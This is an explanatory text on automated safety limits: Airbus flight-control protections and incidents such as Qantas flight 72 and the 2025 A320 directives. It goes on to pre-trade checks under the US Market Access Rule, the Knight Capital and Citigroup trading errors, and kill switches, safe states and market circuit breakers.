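Airbus's hard limits apply in full only in "normal law", the mode in which the aircraft usually flies. According to Lombaerts and colleagues, "alternate law" keeps the load-factor limit but drops the protections for angle of attack and bank. "Direct law" has no protections. Airbus says that all the normal-law protections survive any single system failure, but that certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them.

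Some aircraft turn off stall protection when their systems are failing, because a false reading can make the protection push the nose down in normal flight, as happened with MCAS. A pilot can still avoid a stall without the protection, but may have no way to stop a computer that acts on a false reading. The Airbus A330 therefore switches to alternate law if the angle of attack in its calculations falls below −10 degrees or rises above 30. This check catches only values outside that range, and a false value can easily lie inside it.

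A false reading can also stop the protection from acting when it should. If an angle-of-attack sensor freezes at a low angle, the computers cannot detect that the wing is approaching a stall. In November 2008, an A320 stalled and crashed near Perpignan, France, during low-speed checks, killing all seven people on board. Ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors and the crew did not know, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

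### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight computers pushed the nose down. The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in up against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The wing had not been close to a stall. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by Australia's transport accident investigator, reconstructs what happened.

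Each of the A330's three air data units sends the flight computers its own measurements, including angle of attack. The computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. If one differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.

For most measurements, the computers then used the middle of the three values, so a single wild reading had no effect. Angle of attack was an exception because the first sensor is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both sensors on the right can be wrong together, which makes the middle value wrong too. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side. To guard against bad readings, a rate limit slowed any sudden change in the average. If either sensor strayed too far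 from the middle value, the computers ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.

When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers took one fresh average, without applying the rate limit and without comparing the sensors. This was the flaw. A false reading that arrived at that moment went straight into the calculation. The ATSB describes a simulation that reproduced the first dive:

| Time from start of first spike | Sensor 1 | Angle used by the computers |
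|---|---|---|
| Before | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | First false spike, lasting under a second | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | Second false spike, 50.6° | 26° |
| 1.6 seconds | Back to about 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasted the full second needed to reject the unit. The second one gave an average of (50.6 + 2.3)/2, or about 26 degrees, which was high enough to trigger the protections but below the 30 degrees that would have switched the aircraft to alternate law. The rate limit had not applied when the false value came in, but it then slowed the return of the angle in the computers to the true one, so a spike of 0.4 seconds kept the protections active for about 1.8 seconds.

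Two functions responded to the false angle of attack, and the computers added their commands together. Stall protection contributed 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a function that counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack contributed the other 6. The pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch for 1.8 seconds. The aircraft dropped 650 feet.

A monitor in the first flight computer detected a discrepancy two seconds after the dive began, and a second computer took over the elevators. But the second computer ran the same algorithm on the same bad data, and less than three minutes later the aircraft dived again, falling about 400 feet. Partway through this dive, further computer faults had put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed stall protection and left only the other function's 6 degrees of elevator movement. The crew landed at Learmonth in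 Western Australia 50 minutes after the first dive.

Limits on the protections made the failure less severe. Each function could move the elevators only by a limited amount. Below 500 feet, stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had been too high for two seconds, and the computers would have rejected the faulty unit before then. The second function worked only above Mach 0.65, with the flaps and landing gear retracted. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even if the crew did nothing. The ATSB therefore classified the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic.

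It was the only known event of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That is about 0.4 per ten million hours, within the limit of one per ten million for a hazardous failure, but the true rate could be well above or below that figure because it is based on a single event. Nobody had calculated the risk in advance because nobody had thought of the scenario. Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the system in 1991 and 1992, but had not fully considered what would happen if a unit sent frequent spikes. It redesigned the algorithm after the accident.

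Investigators never established why the air data unit had failed. It had probably labelled the value of another measurement as angle of attack. The unit worked normally again after being switched off and on. The ATSB considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had triggered the failure, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

### Two frozen sensors

Only one of the three angle-of-attack sensors was wrong on the Qantas flight, but two failed on an A321 that took off from Bilbao in rain on 5 November 2014 with 109 people aboard. They froze about a minute apart as the aircraft climbed. According to the BFU, both stuck at around 4.5 degrees, which was an ordinary reading at the time. But as the Mach number rose, alpha-prot, the threshold for stall protection, fell to 4.2 degrees, so the unchanged reading was now above it.

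When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, then had to keep pulling to hold the altitude. The computers had rejected the third sensor, the only one still working, because its readings differed from those of the other two.

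This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more protections at the same time. Comparing three sensors protects against a single fault, but not against two sensors going wrong in the same way. The ATSB reports that when Airbus designed the A330, it judged a simultaneous failure of two air data units or related components "extremely improbable". That may be true of unrelated faults, but ice can affect two sensors during the same climb.

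After exchanging messages with technicians on the ground, the crew disabled the protection almost an hour after the descent began by switching off one of the two air data units connected to a frozen sensor. The aircraft changed to alternate law, and the pilot no longer had to pull on the stick. A month later, Airbus told crews how to force this change by switching off two of the three units. It warned that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day.

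The incident supports a different argument for an override. Rogers wanted pilots to be able to exceed a correct limit in an emergency, but this crew needed to escape a limit that was acting on false data. When its data are wrong, a protection that only refuses commands can prevent the pilot from making a manoeuvre, and one that also issues commands can put a healthy aircraft into a dive.

### The A320 directives of 2025 and 2026

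On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the investigation record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigator BEA, says that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds and that the event probably occurred during a switchover between the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces for pitch and roll. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the second ELAC as the cause.

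On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event showed that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025), issued the same day by the European regulator, was more cautious about the cause, calling a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor". It warned that in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength.

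The directive required airlines to replace or modify ELACs running software version L104 before an affected aircraft's next flight after 29 November, except for short flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The replacement version was L103+. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, the order affected around 6,000 aircraft. Newer aircraft mostly needed a recent software update reversed, which took a few hours at most, while some older ones needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft it covers in the United States might need the change.

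EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July 2026. It keeps the original requirements, clarifies which computers are affected, allows approved ELACs other than L103+ and requires changes to the flight manual. It still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

Other accounts are more definite. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper by the UN aviation agency's Asia-Pacific office for a regional safety meeting that December, gives the root cause as a vulnerability to radiation that can corrupt flight control data. New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) reports that Airbus engineers reached a similar conclusion after ruling out the alternatives. In its account, a particle flipped one bit in the computer's memory, and the L104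 software failed to catch the error. The magazine traces the particle to an exploding star, while Airbus and ICAO point to the sun. An examination of the computers found no physical damage, and rewriting the memory would have erased the flipped bit. The NTSB had not published its final report when the article appeared in August 2026.

It is also unclear whether an envelope protection gave the false command. New York magazine says in one place that the computer wrongly calculated too high an angle of attack, and in another that it wrongly sensed a rapid climb. The ordinary control law could have responded to a false climb without any protection becoming active.

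Load-factor protection is supposed to prevent EASA's worst case. On the A320 family, that protection is software in the flight control computers, which include the ELACs. A fault in an ELAC could therefore produce a dangerous elevator command and also disable the limit that should have stopped it. The aircraft would then depend on the other ELAC to detect the fault and take over before the structure failed.

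## Pre-trade checks under the US Market Access Rule

On the Lion Air flight, each MCAS command stayed within its limit, but together they moved the stabiliser too far because nothing capped the total. A trading program can fail in the same way with money, and thousands of times faster. Its commands are orders to buy or sell, and its actuator is the connection that carries them to an exchange. US law requires pre-trade checks, which are automatic tests that an order must pass before it reaches the market. A pre-trade check normally blocks the whole order if it fails, whereas a limiter on a control surface trims a command that is too large.

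### How an order reaches an exchange

Only members of a stock exchange can send orders directly to it, and most members are broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Each broker-dealer has an identifier that marks its orders. The broker-dealer is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier, even when a customer's computer made the trading decision.

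Traditionally, the customer gave the broker an order and the broker placed it. Hedge funds and other institutions with fast trading programs wanted brokers to be less involved. With direct market access, the customer's program creates the order, which still passes through the broker's systems on its way to the exchange. With sponsored access, the order carries the broker's identifier but bypasses the broker's systems. Reducing the broker's role saved time and money and helped customers keep their strategies confidential.

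Some brokers applied no checks to sponsored orders, a practice known as unfiltered or "naked" access. Such a broker might not know what a customer was trading in the broker's name and had no way to stop it. Some relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own checks.

The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, calculated how much a faulty trading program could order before anyone noticed. Programs could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. At 1,000 orders a second, a program that kept ordering 300 shares at $20 each would send 120,000 orders in two minutes. Each order would be worth only $6,000, but together they would be worth $720 million.

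The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. Every order must pass the broker's checks before it reaches an exchange or a similar trading venue, so naked access is no longer legal. The rule covers shares, options, bonds and some swaps, but not futures. It applies to orders from people as well as programs, and to market makers' standing offers to buy and sell.

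### What the rule requires

The broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for trading with its own money, and refuse orders that would exceed them. Each threshold applies to a total, so a customer cannot get round it by splitting a large order into small ones. The rule doesn't give a dollar figure. According to the SEC staff guidance *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker should use reasonable business judgement, based on factors such as the customer's finances and trading patterns. It should be ready to show how the figure meaningfully limits its exposure, and must keep reviewing whether it is still appropriate.

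A second group of checks deals with probable mistakes. The broker must reject orders whose price or size falls outside set bounds, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. A typical price check would reject an order to buy a share for far more than its current price.

Regulatory checks block orders that would break the law. For example, a short seller, who sells shares without owning them, generally has to arrange to borrow the shares first or have good reason to think they can be borrowed. The broker must also block trades in securities that it or the customer may not trade, and keep unauthorised people off its trading systems. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, which can alert them to a problem but arrive too late to block the trade.

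At least once a year, the broker must review how well its checks work and document the review. Its chief executive must certify that the checks comply with the rule.

The law requires checks that are "reasonably designed" to prevent bad orders, so a broker does not have to guarantee that none will get through. But a regulator can fine a broker for badly designed checks before they have let anything harmful through.

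### Direct and exclusive control

The rule puts the checks under the "direct and exclusive control" of the broker that provides access, so that customers cannot raise their own limits. According to the SEC's staff, the broker must be able to monitor the checks directly, and only the broker may adjust them in real time. A customer who reaches a limit has to ask the broker to raise it. These requirements apply even if the customer is another broker in the same corporate group.

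The broker can use software from an exchange or another supplier, provided that the broker controls the software and the supplier is independent of the customer. A close business relationship with the customer could compromise the supplier's independence, even if the two have different owners. The broker must investigate whether the software works and not rely solely on the supplier's assurances.

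The one exception is that a broker can sign over specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker and knows the end customer better. The first broker remains responsible for those checks, and it can't sign over the financial ones.

These provisions separate the limit from a customer's trading program. They offer less protection when the broker's own program goes wrong, because the same firm then owns both the program and the limit. The failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup were both of this kind.

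### Caps on one order and caps on the total

Suppose a broker rejects any order above $1 million, and a faulty algorithm sends 100 orders a second, each just under the cap. Every order passes, and the algorithm commits nearly $100 million a second. The cap limits the value of each order, but not how many orders the algorithm sends each second or how long it keeps sending them.

A cumulative cap of C dollars stops an algorithm that sends r orders per second, each worth v dollars, after C/(rv) seconds. At 100 orders per second and $1 million per order, a $50 million cap stops it after half a second, or about 50 orders. In the SEC's example, the orders are worth only $6,000 each, so the $1 million per-order cap would never block one, but the cumulative cap would stop the program after a little over eight seconds.

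The other checks would have mixed results against the algorithm that sends 100 orders a second:

| Check | Example setting | Effect on the faulty algorithm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | $1 million per order | None | Large numbers of smaller orders |
| Price | Within 5% of the current quote | None if it trades at market prices | Unwanted orders at normal prices |
| Duplicates | Three identical orders a second | Blocks the fourth and later copies | Orders that differ slightly |
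| Order rate | 20 orders a second | Slows it to $20 million a second | A fault that continues for a long time |
| Restricted securities | A list of forbidden shares | None if the shares are not on the list | Unwanted orders for any other share |
| Cumulative value | $50 million | Stops it in half a second | Mistakes that total less than $50 million |

The cumulative cap also depends on how the broker calculates the total. If the total includes only completed trades, the algorithm can have far more than $50 million in orders waiting at the exchange. If the total reaches the check d seconds late, the algorithm can overshoot the cap by rvd dollars, just as water keeps flowing while the tank's valve closes. A delay of a fifth of a second would let through another $20 million.

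Subtracting sales from purchases also leaves a gap, because an algorithm that buys $1 billion of some shares and sells $1 billion of others would appear to have no position. If a broker sets a separate $50 million cap at each of five exchanges, its combined cap is $250 million. The SEC's staff say that a broker with several stand-alone systems has to coordinate them.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, about a year after the rule took effect, a fault at the broker Knight Capital produced millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail, though Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

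The fault was in SMARS, a program that received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had its own cumulative limit. It counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

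In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers over several days but missed one, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, an order with the flag would start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

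Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders that morning. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but did not send this information to SMARS. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers too and began to handle their orders.

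By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of them and sold $3.15 billion short in the other 74. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight had checks against erroneous orders, but most were applied before orders reached SMARS. Those checks could not catch the fault because the 212 parent orders were genuine and the bad orders arose later, inside the router. The SEC found that Knight should have had controls immediately before orders left for the market, such as one comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. One price limit carried over to child orders, but it did not apply to orders that, like these 212, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. A cap on order size would probably not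 have helped much either, since the trades averaged only about 100 shares.

A cumulative cap would have helped, and the rule required one. Knight's unwanted trades accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million position limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic $2 million cap would have stopped the orders in about a second, and a $100 million cap for the whole firm in about 40 seconds. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, stopping at $100 million would have cost Knight around $7 million. The cap would have needed to add purchases and short sales together, because they differed by only $350 million.

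Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, and it lagged when volumes were high. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The yearly review and certification had not found these gaps. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department listed the existing checks and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk accidentally used test data to produce real quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to prevent that mistake but did not review its protection against erroneous orders more broadly. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating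 that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC also noted in its order that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event. But a working cumulative cap would have limited the loss whatever had caused the orders, including faults that nobody had thought to check for.

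### Citigroup's London error

A Citigroup trader in London entered a much larger erroneous order on 2 May 2022, but the firm's limits stopped most of it. The Market Access Rule did not apply to these trades, though British regulators have similar requirements. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces the order through Citigroup's systems.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the dollar-amount box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the result was a basket of 349 stock orders worth about $444 billion. The trader then checked the total in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by their price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields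 showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

Citigroup's order-entry system had hard and soft limits, called blocks, and displayed warnings from both in a single pop-up window. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the order produced 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks. The window showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down.

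The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders, which made up more than half of the basket's value. But the average order was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. The $2 billion limit for a single stock was 34 times the size of the entire intended trade.

The $100 million limit on the basket as a whole was soft, and because of the missing market data, its warning showed only that the value could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

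| What happened | Stock orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended orders after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
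| Citigroup sold shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The FCA identified two missing hard blocks, either of which would have stopped the whole basket. The first was a cap on a basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the firm had never introduced it in London. The second was a block on orders above 95 per cent of a stock's average daily trading volume. The London desk had this block for orders sent directly to exchanges or outside brokers, but not for orders sent through Citigroup's trading algorithms, as the basket's orders were.

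The trader had selected an algorithm designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which acted as an accidental rate limit. Because of this and the suspensions, Citigroup had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion in the trading system when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later.

One control suspended some orders but would have caught more if Citigroup had not loosened it two years earlier. It stopped trading in a stock once the price had moved by a set percentage since the order was placed. In March 2020 staff raised this limit from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made markets more volatile. Nobody reviewed the limit again until after the error.

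The people monitoring the trades did not stop them. The team that normally monitored the algorithms was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, the desk phoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had noticed the mistake when a risk system showed an unexpected, growing short position.

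Within five minutes of the first sales, a broad index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. By then Citigroup had added the basket cap and the volume limit in London, cut the hard block for a single stock to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 per cent. The $4 billion basket cap would still let through an order 60 times larger than the trader intended, so the smaller limits remain important.

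The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. In May that year, a client moving its shares from another bank had asked Citigroup to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of one company at the same closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million single-order limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

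In that case the staff had a legitimate reason to get round a limit on single orders, and they did it simply by splitting the order. The rejections also made a harmless pair of trades risky, because only one side went through. A refused order can therefore leave a firm worse off, especially if it was meant to balance another.

### Weaknesses that regulators still find

Fifteen years after the Market Access Rule took effect, some brokers still fail to meet its basic requirements. *Market Access Rule*, a chapter in the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, lists recurring weaknesses but not how many firms have each one.

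Some brokers set limits too high for their business or cannot show why they chose them. Others have inadequate procedures for raising a customer's limit during the day. They may not require approval, record a reason, or make sure that a temporary increase ends. If a broker raises a limit for each unusually busy day and never lowers it, the limit eventually reflects the customer's busiest day ever. Citigroup similarly left a price control at its pandemic level for more than two years.

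FINRA also finds brokers that exclude certain types of order from their price checks, as Knight did with orders for the opening auction. Some run separate checking systems without combining the results, so they can miss a customer who sends too many messages in total across several exchanges. Others let an exchange set their financial limits, or use a supplier's software without understanding how it works. A broker that does either no longer has direct and exclusive control, even if the checks are good.

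FINRA's recommended practices include automatic controls that return temporary limits to their original values, and tests of whether hard blocks stop an order. Staff who release an order after a soft warning should record why, and a supervisor should review their reasons. FINRA also suggests having a substitute price ready, such as the previous day's close, in case the usual data are missing. At Citigroup, a substitute price could have given the trader a meaningful warning about the size of the basket. When a program splits up a large order, FINRA suggests comparing later child orders with the market price at the time the first one went out, which shows the combined effect of many small orders.

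FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* covers a 2026 settlement between the exchange and the broker that involved several of the same problems. According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, the firm compared each order with the stock's average daily trading volume but set the limit at 500 per cent, so an order for four times that volume would have passed. The firm later cut the limit to 30 per cent. Until July 2025, it also had no adequate system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks.

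In September 2023, the firm's predecessor had settled with four self-regulatory organisations over the same volume check and overrides. It said then that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but Nasdaq Texas found that it had not. The new fine was $85,000, part of a $225,000 total that also covered a similar case. For a large broker, that may well be less than it costs to maintain the checks properly.

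In June, the SEC proposed a small change to the Market Access Rule as part of a larger reform. Its proposal, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), would abolish Rule 611, which restricts trades at prices worse than those displayed at other exchanges. The Market Access Rule exempts brokers from most of its requirements when they route orders between exchanges to comply with Rule 611, so the SEC would have to amend that exemption. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the amendment as conforming. The requirements for credit limits, erroneous-order checks, and direct and exclusive control would stay in place.

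## Kill switches, trading halts and the need for a safe state

A faulty program can keep trading as long as its orders pass the broker's pre-trade checks. A kill switch immediately stops all further commands from a system, whatever is wrong with them. A trading firm may have one for each program, one for each trader and one for the whole firm. The switch works only when a person or an automatic trigger activates it, and it leaves unfinished whatever the system was doing at that moment.

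### Price bands and circuit breakers

Two other controls stop trading by everyone, including firms whose systems are working properly. The first is the single-stock price band. US rules forbid trading a stock at a price too far from its average over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5 per cent either way for most large companies, and wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a stock can still lose far more than 5 per cent in a day if it falls slowly enough.

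The second is the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all US stock trading when the S&P 500 index falls a set percentage below the previous day's close.

| Control | What it stops | What sets it off | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | One order | The order breaks a rule | The order never reaches the market |
| Kill switch | All orders from a program, trader or firm | A person's decision or an automatic trigger | Until someone restarts the system |
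| Single-stock price band | Trades outside the band, then all trading in the stock | Quotes stuck at the edge for 15 seconds | Five minutes, or longer if the exchange extends it |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All US stock trading | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent | 15 minutes at 7 and at 13 per cent, the rest of the day at 20 |

From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, only a 20 per cent fall stops trading. Price bands and circuit breakers respond only to prices, so neither would stop a program that loses its owner's money without moving the market much.

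### What the rules require

The US Market Access Rule does not mention kill switches and leaves brokers to decide how to shut down a faulty system. In its 2022 oversight report, FINRA asked highly automated firms what controls they use, "such as kill switches", to respond to misbehaving algorithms or market-wide events. But an examiner's question is weaker than a legal requirement, and a firm could answer it by describing some other control.

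Article 12 of RTS 6, the EU's standard for algorithmic trading firms, requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one source without stopping the rest. Compliance staff must have access to this "kill functionality" or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

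RTS 6 also requires an automatic stop. Firms must count how many times a trading strategy has run, and after a preset number of repetitions the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This limits how long a fault can repeat even if nobody is watching, provided the firm chooses a sensible number.

### What remains after the stop

When someone pulls the switch, the firm's systems stop sending new orders. But any resting orders, which are already at the exchange waiting for someone to accept their price, can still trade until the exchange processes a cancellation. The switch therefore has to let cancellations through while it blocks everything else. If the firm unplugs its connection instead, it can't cancel anything, and its resting orders stay in the market unless the exchange automatically removes them when a member disconnects.

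The switch does not affect shares the firm has already bought or sold. Knight Capital, for example, still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after it stopped the orders. A stop can also create risk by interrupting a trade halfway. Suppose a program buys $50 million of shares and sells index futures of the same value, so that a general fall in the market costs it almost nothing. If the switch stops the program when it has bought all the shares but sold only half the futures, $25 million of the shares are left unhedged, and a 3 per cent fall in the market would cost $750,000.

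Some positions need continual trading to stay safe. A firm that has sold call options, which give their buyers the right to purchase a stock at a fixed price, usually holds some of the stock to offset its losses if the price rises. The higher the price goes, the more stock the firm needs. If a kill switch stops the purchases, each further rise costs the firm more than the last.

### The safe state

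A safe state is a condition that stays safe without further action by the controller. The water tank has one because a spring shuts its inlet valve if the power fails, so the level cannot rise. Many process plants work on the same principle, so their protective systems can stop the process when a signal or power is lost.

Stopping the main process does not always produce a safe state. In a nuclear reactor, control rods can end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. For a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is around 200 megawatts, which the cooling system has to remove. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011 shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed knocked out the power for cooling, and all three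 cores melted.

An aircraft in flight has no safe state. If all commands to its control surfaces stopped, it would keep moving, and the next gust could upset it with nobody able to correct it. The nearest safe state is on the ground, which the crew of Qantas flight 72 needed 50 minutes to reach after the first dive. Aircraft designers therefore make sure that control passes to a backup, such as a second computer, a simpler control law or the pilot. Unlike the spring on the tank's valve, which has to work only once, that backup has to keep working for the rest of the flight.

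Stopping a trading program is safe when it has no open positions, but can expose the firm to losses when the program must keep adjusting its hedges. In the second case, the firm can allow only orders that reduce its positions. This brings the program closer to a safe state, but somebody has to choose those orders, and selling a large position quickly pushes the price down. Stopping can also be unsafe outside trading. If an AI agent moving a company's records between two databases has deleted the old copies before finishing the new ones, stopping it leaves the records incomplete.

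### Who pulls the switch, and when

Suppose a faulty program trades $500,000 of shares a second. RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. In five seconds, the program would trade $2.5 million. If the person on duty then needed a minute to check the screens and decide, the program would trade another $30 million. An automatic trigger that acts in a tenth of a second would limit the total to $50,000.

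But an automatic trigger cannot tell a fault from an unusually busy day except through the signals somebody has given it, such as the number of orders, the size of the positions or the losses so far. A sensitive trigger will often stop healthy systems. Let p be the probability that the system is faulty, L the loss from letting a fault continue, and C the cost of stopping a healthy system. Stopping is worthwhile on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

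p > C / (C + L).

If a needless stop costs $1 million and an unchecked fault costs $19 million, the firm should stop trading whenever the probability of a fault is above 5 per cent. At exactly 5 per cent, 19 out of 20 stops would be false alarms. A trader who has to explain each of them will be tempted to wait for better evidence, which is one reason to give compliance staff access to the kill switch.

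The formula also shows why the safe state matters. Where stopping does little harm, as with the tank, a firm can stop on slight suspicion. If stopping a healthy system does as much harm as letting a fault run, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Cutting off all control of an aircraft could be worse than most faults, so the threshold would be higher still.

### When a halt changes behaviour

A market-wide circuit breaker has public thresholds and acts automatically, which seems to avoid the problem of a hesitant trader but also lets traders anticipate a halt. China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and suspended it within a week. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day.

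On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 per cent early in the afternoon. The loss reached 7 per cent about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the first halt came within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and the market then reopened for only about two minutes. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

Economists call the likely cause a magnet effect. Anyone who might need to sell that day has a reason to sell before a halt, and those sales push the index closer to the threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in a 1994 paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, which showed that traders may bring their trades forward and so make a halt more likely. In China, worried investors had little time to get out because the second threshold was only two percentage points below the first, compared with six in the United States.

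The Chinese episode is suggestive, but investors had other reasons to be afraid that week. The currency was falling, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese shares also kept falling after the breaker was removed, and the Shanghai index dropped more than 6 per cent on 26 January. The breaker may have sped up the selling on two days without causing the wider decline.

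Defenders of trading halts argue that a market in free fall is already failing to match buyers and sellers. The task force that President Reagan appointed after the 1987 crash argued that circuit breakers give firms time to check whether their trading partners can pay, and give buyers time to notice that prices are low. It said they also make it clear that the market cannot absorb unlimited selling.

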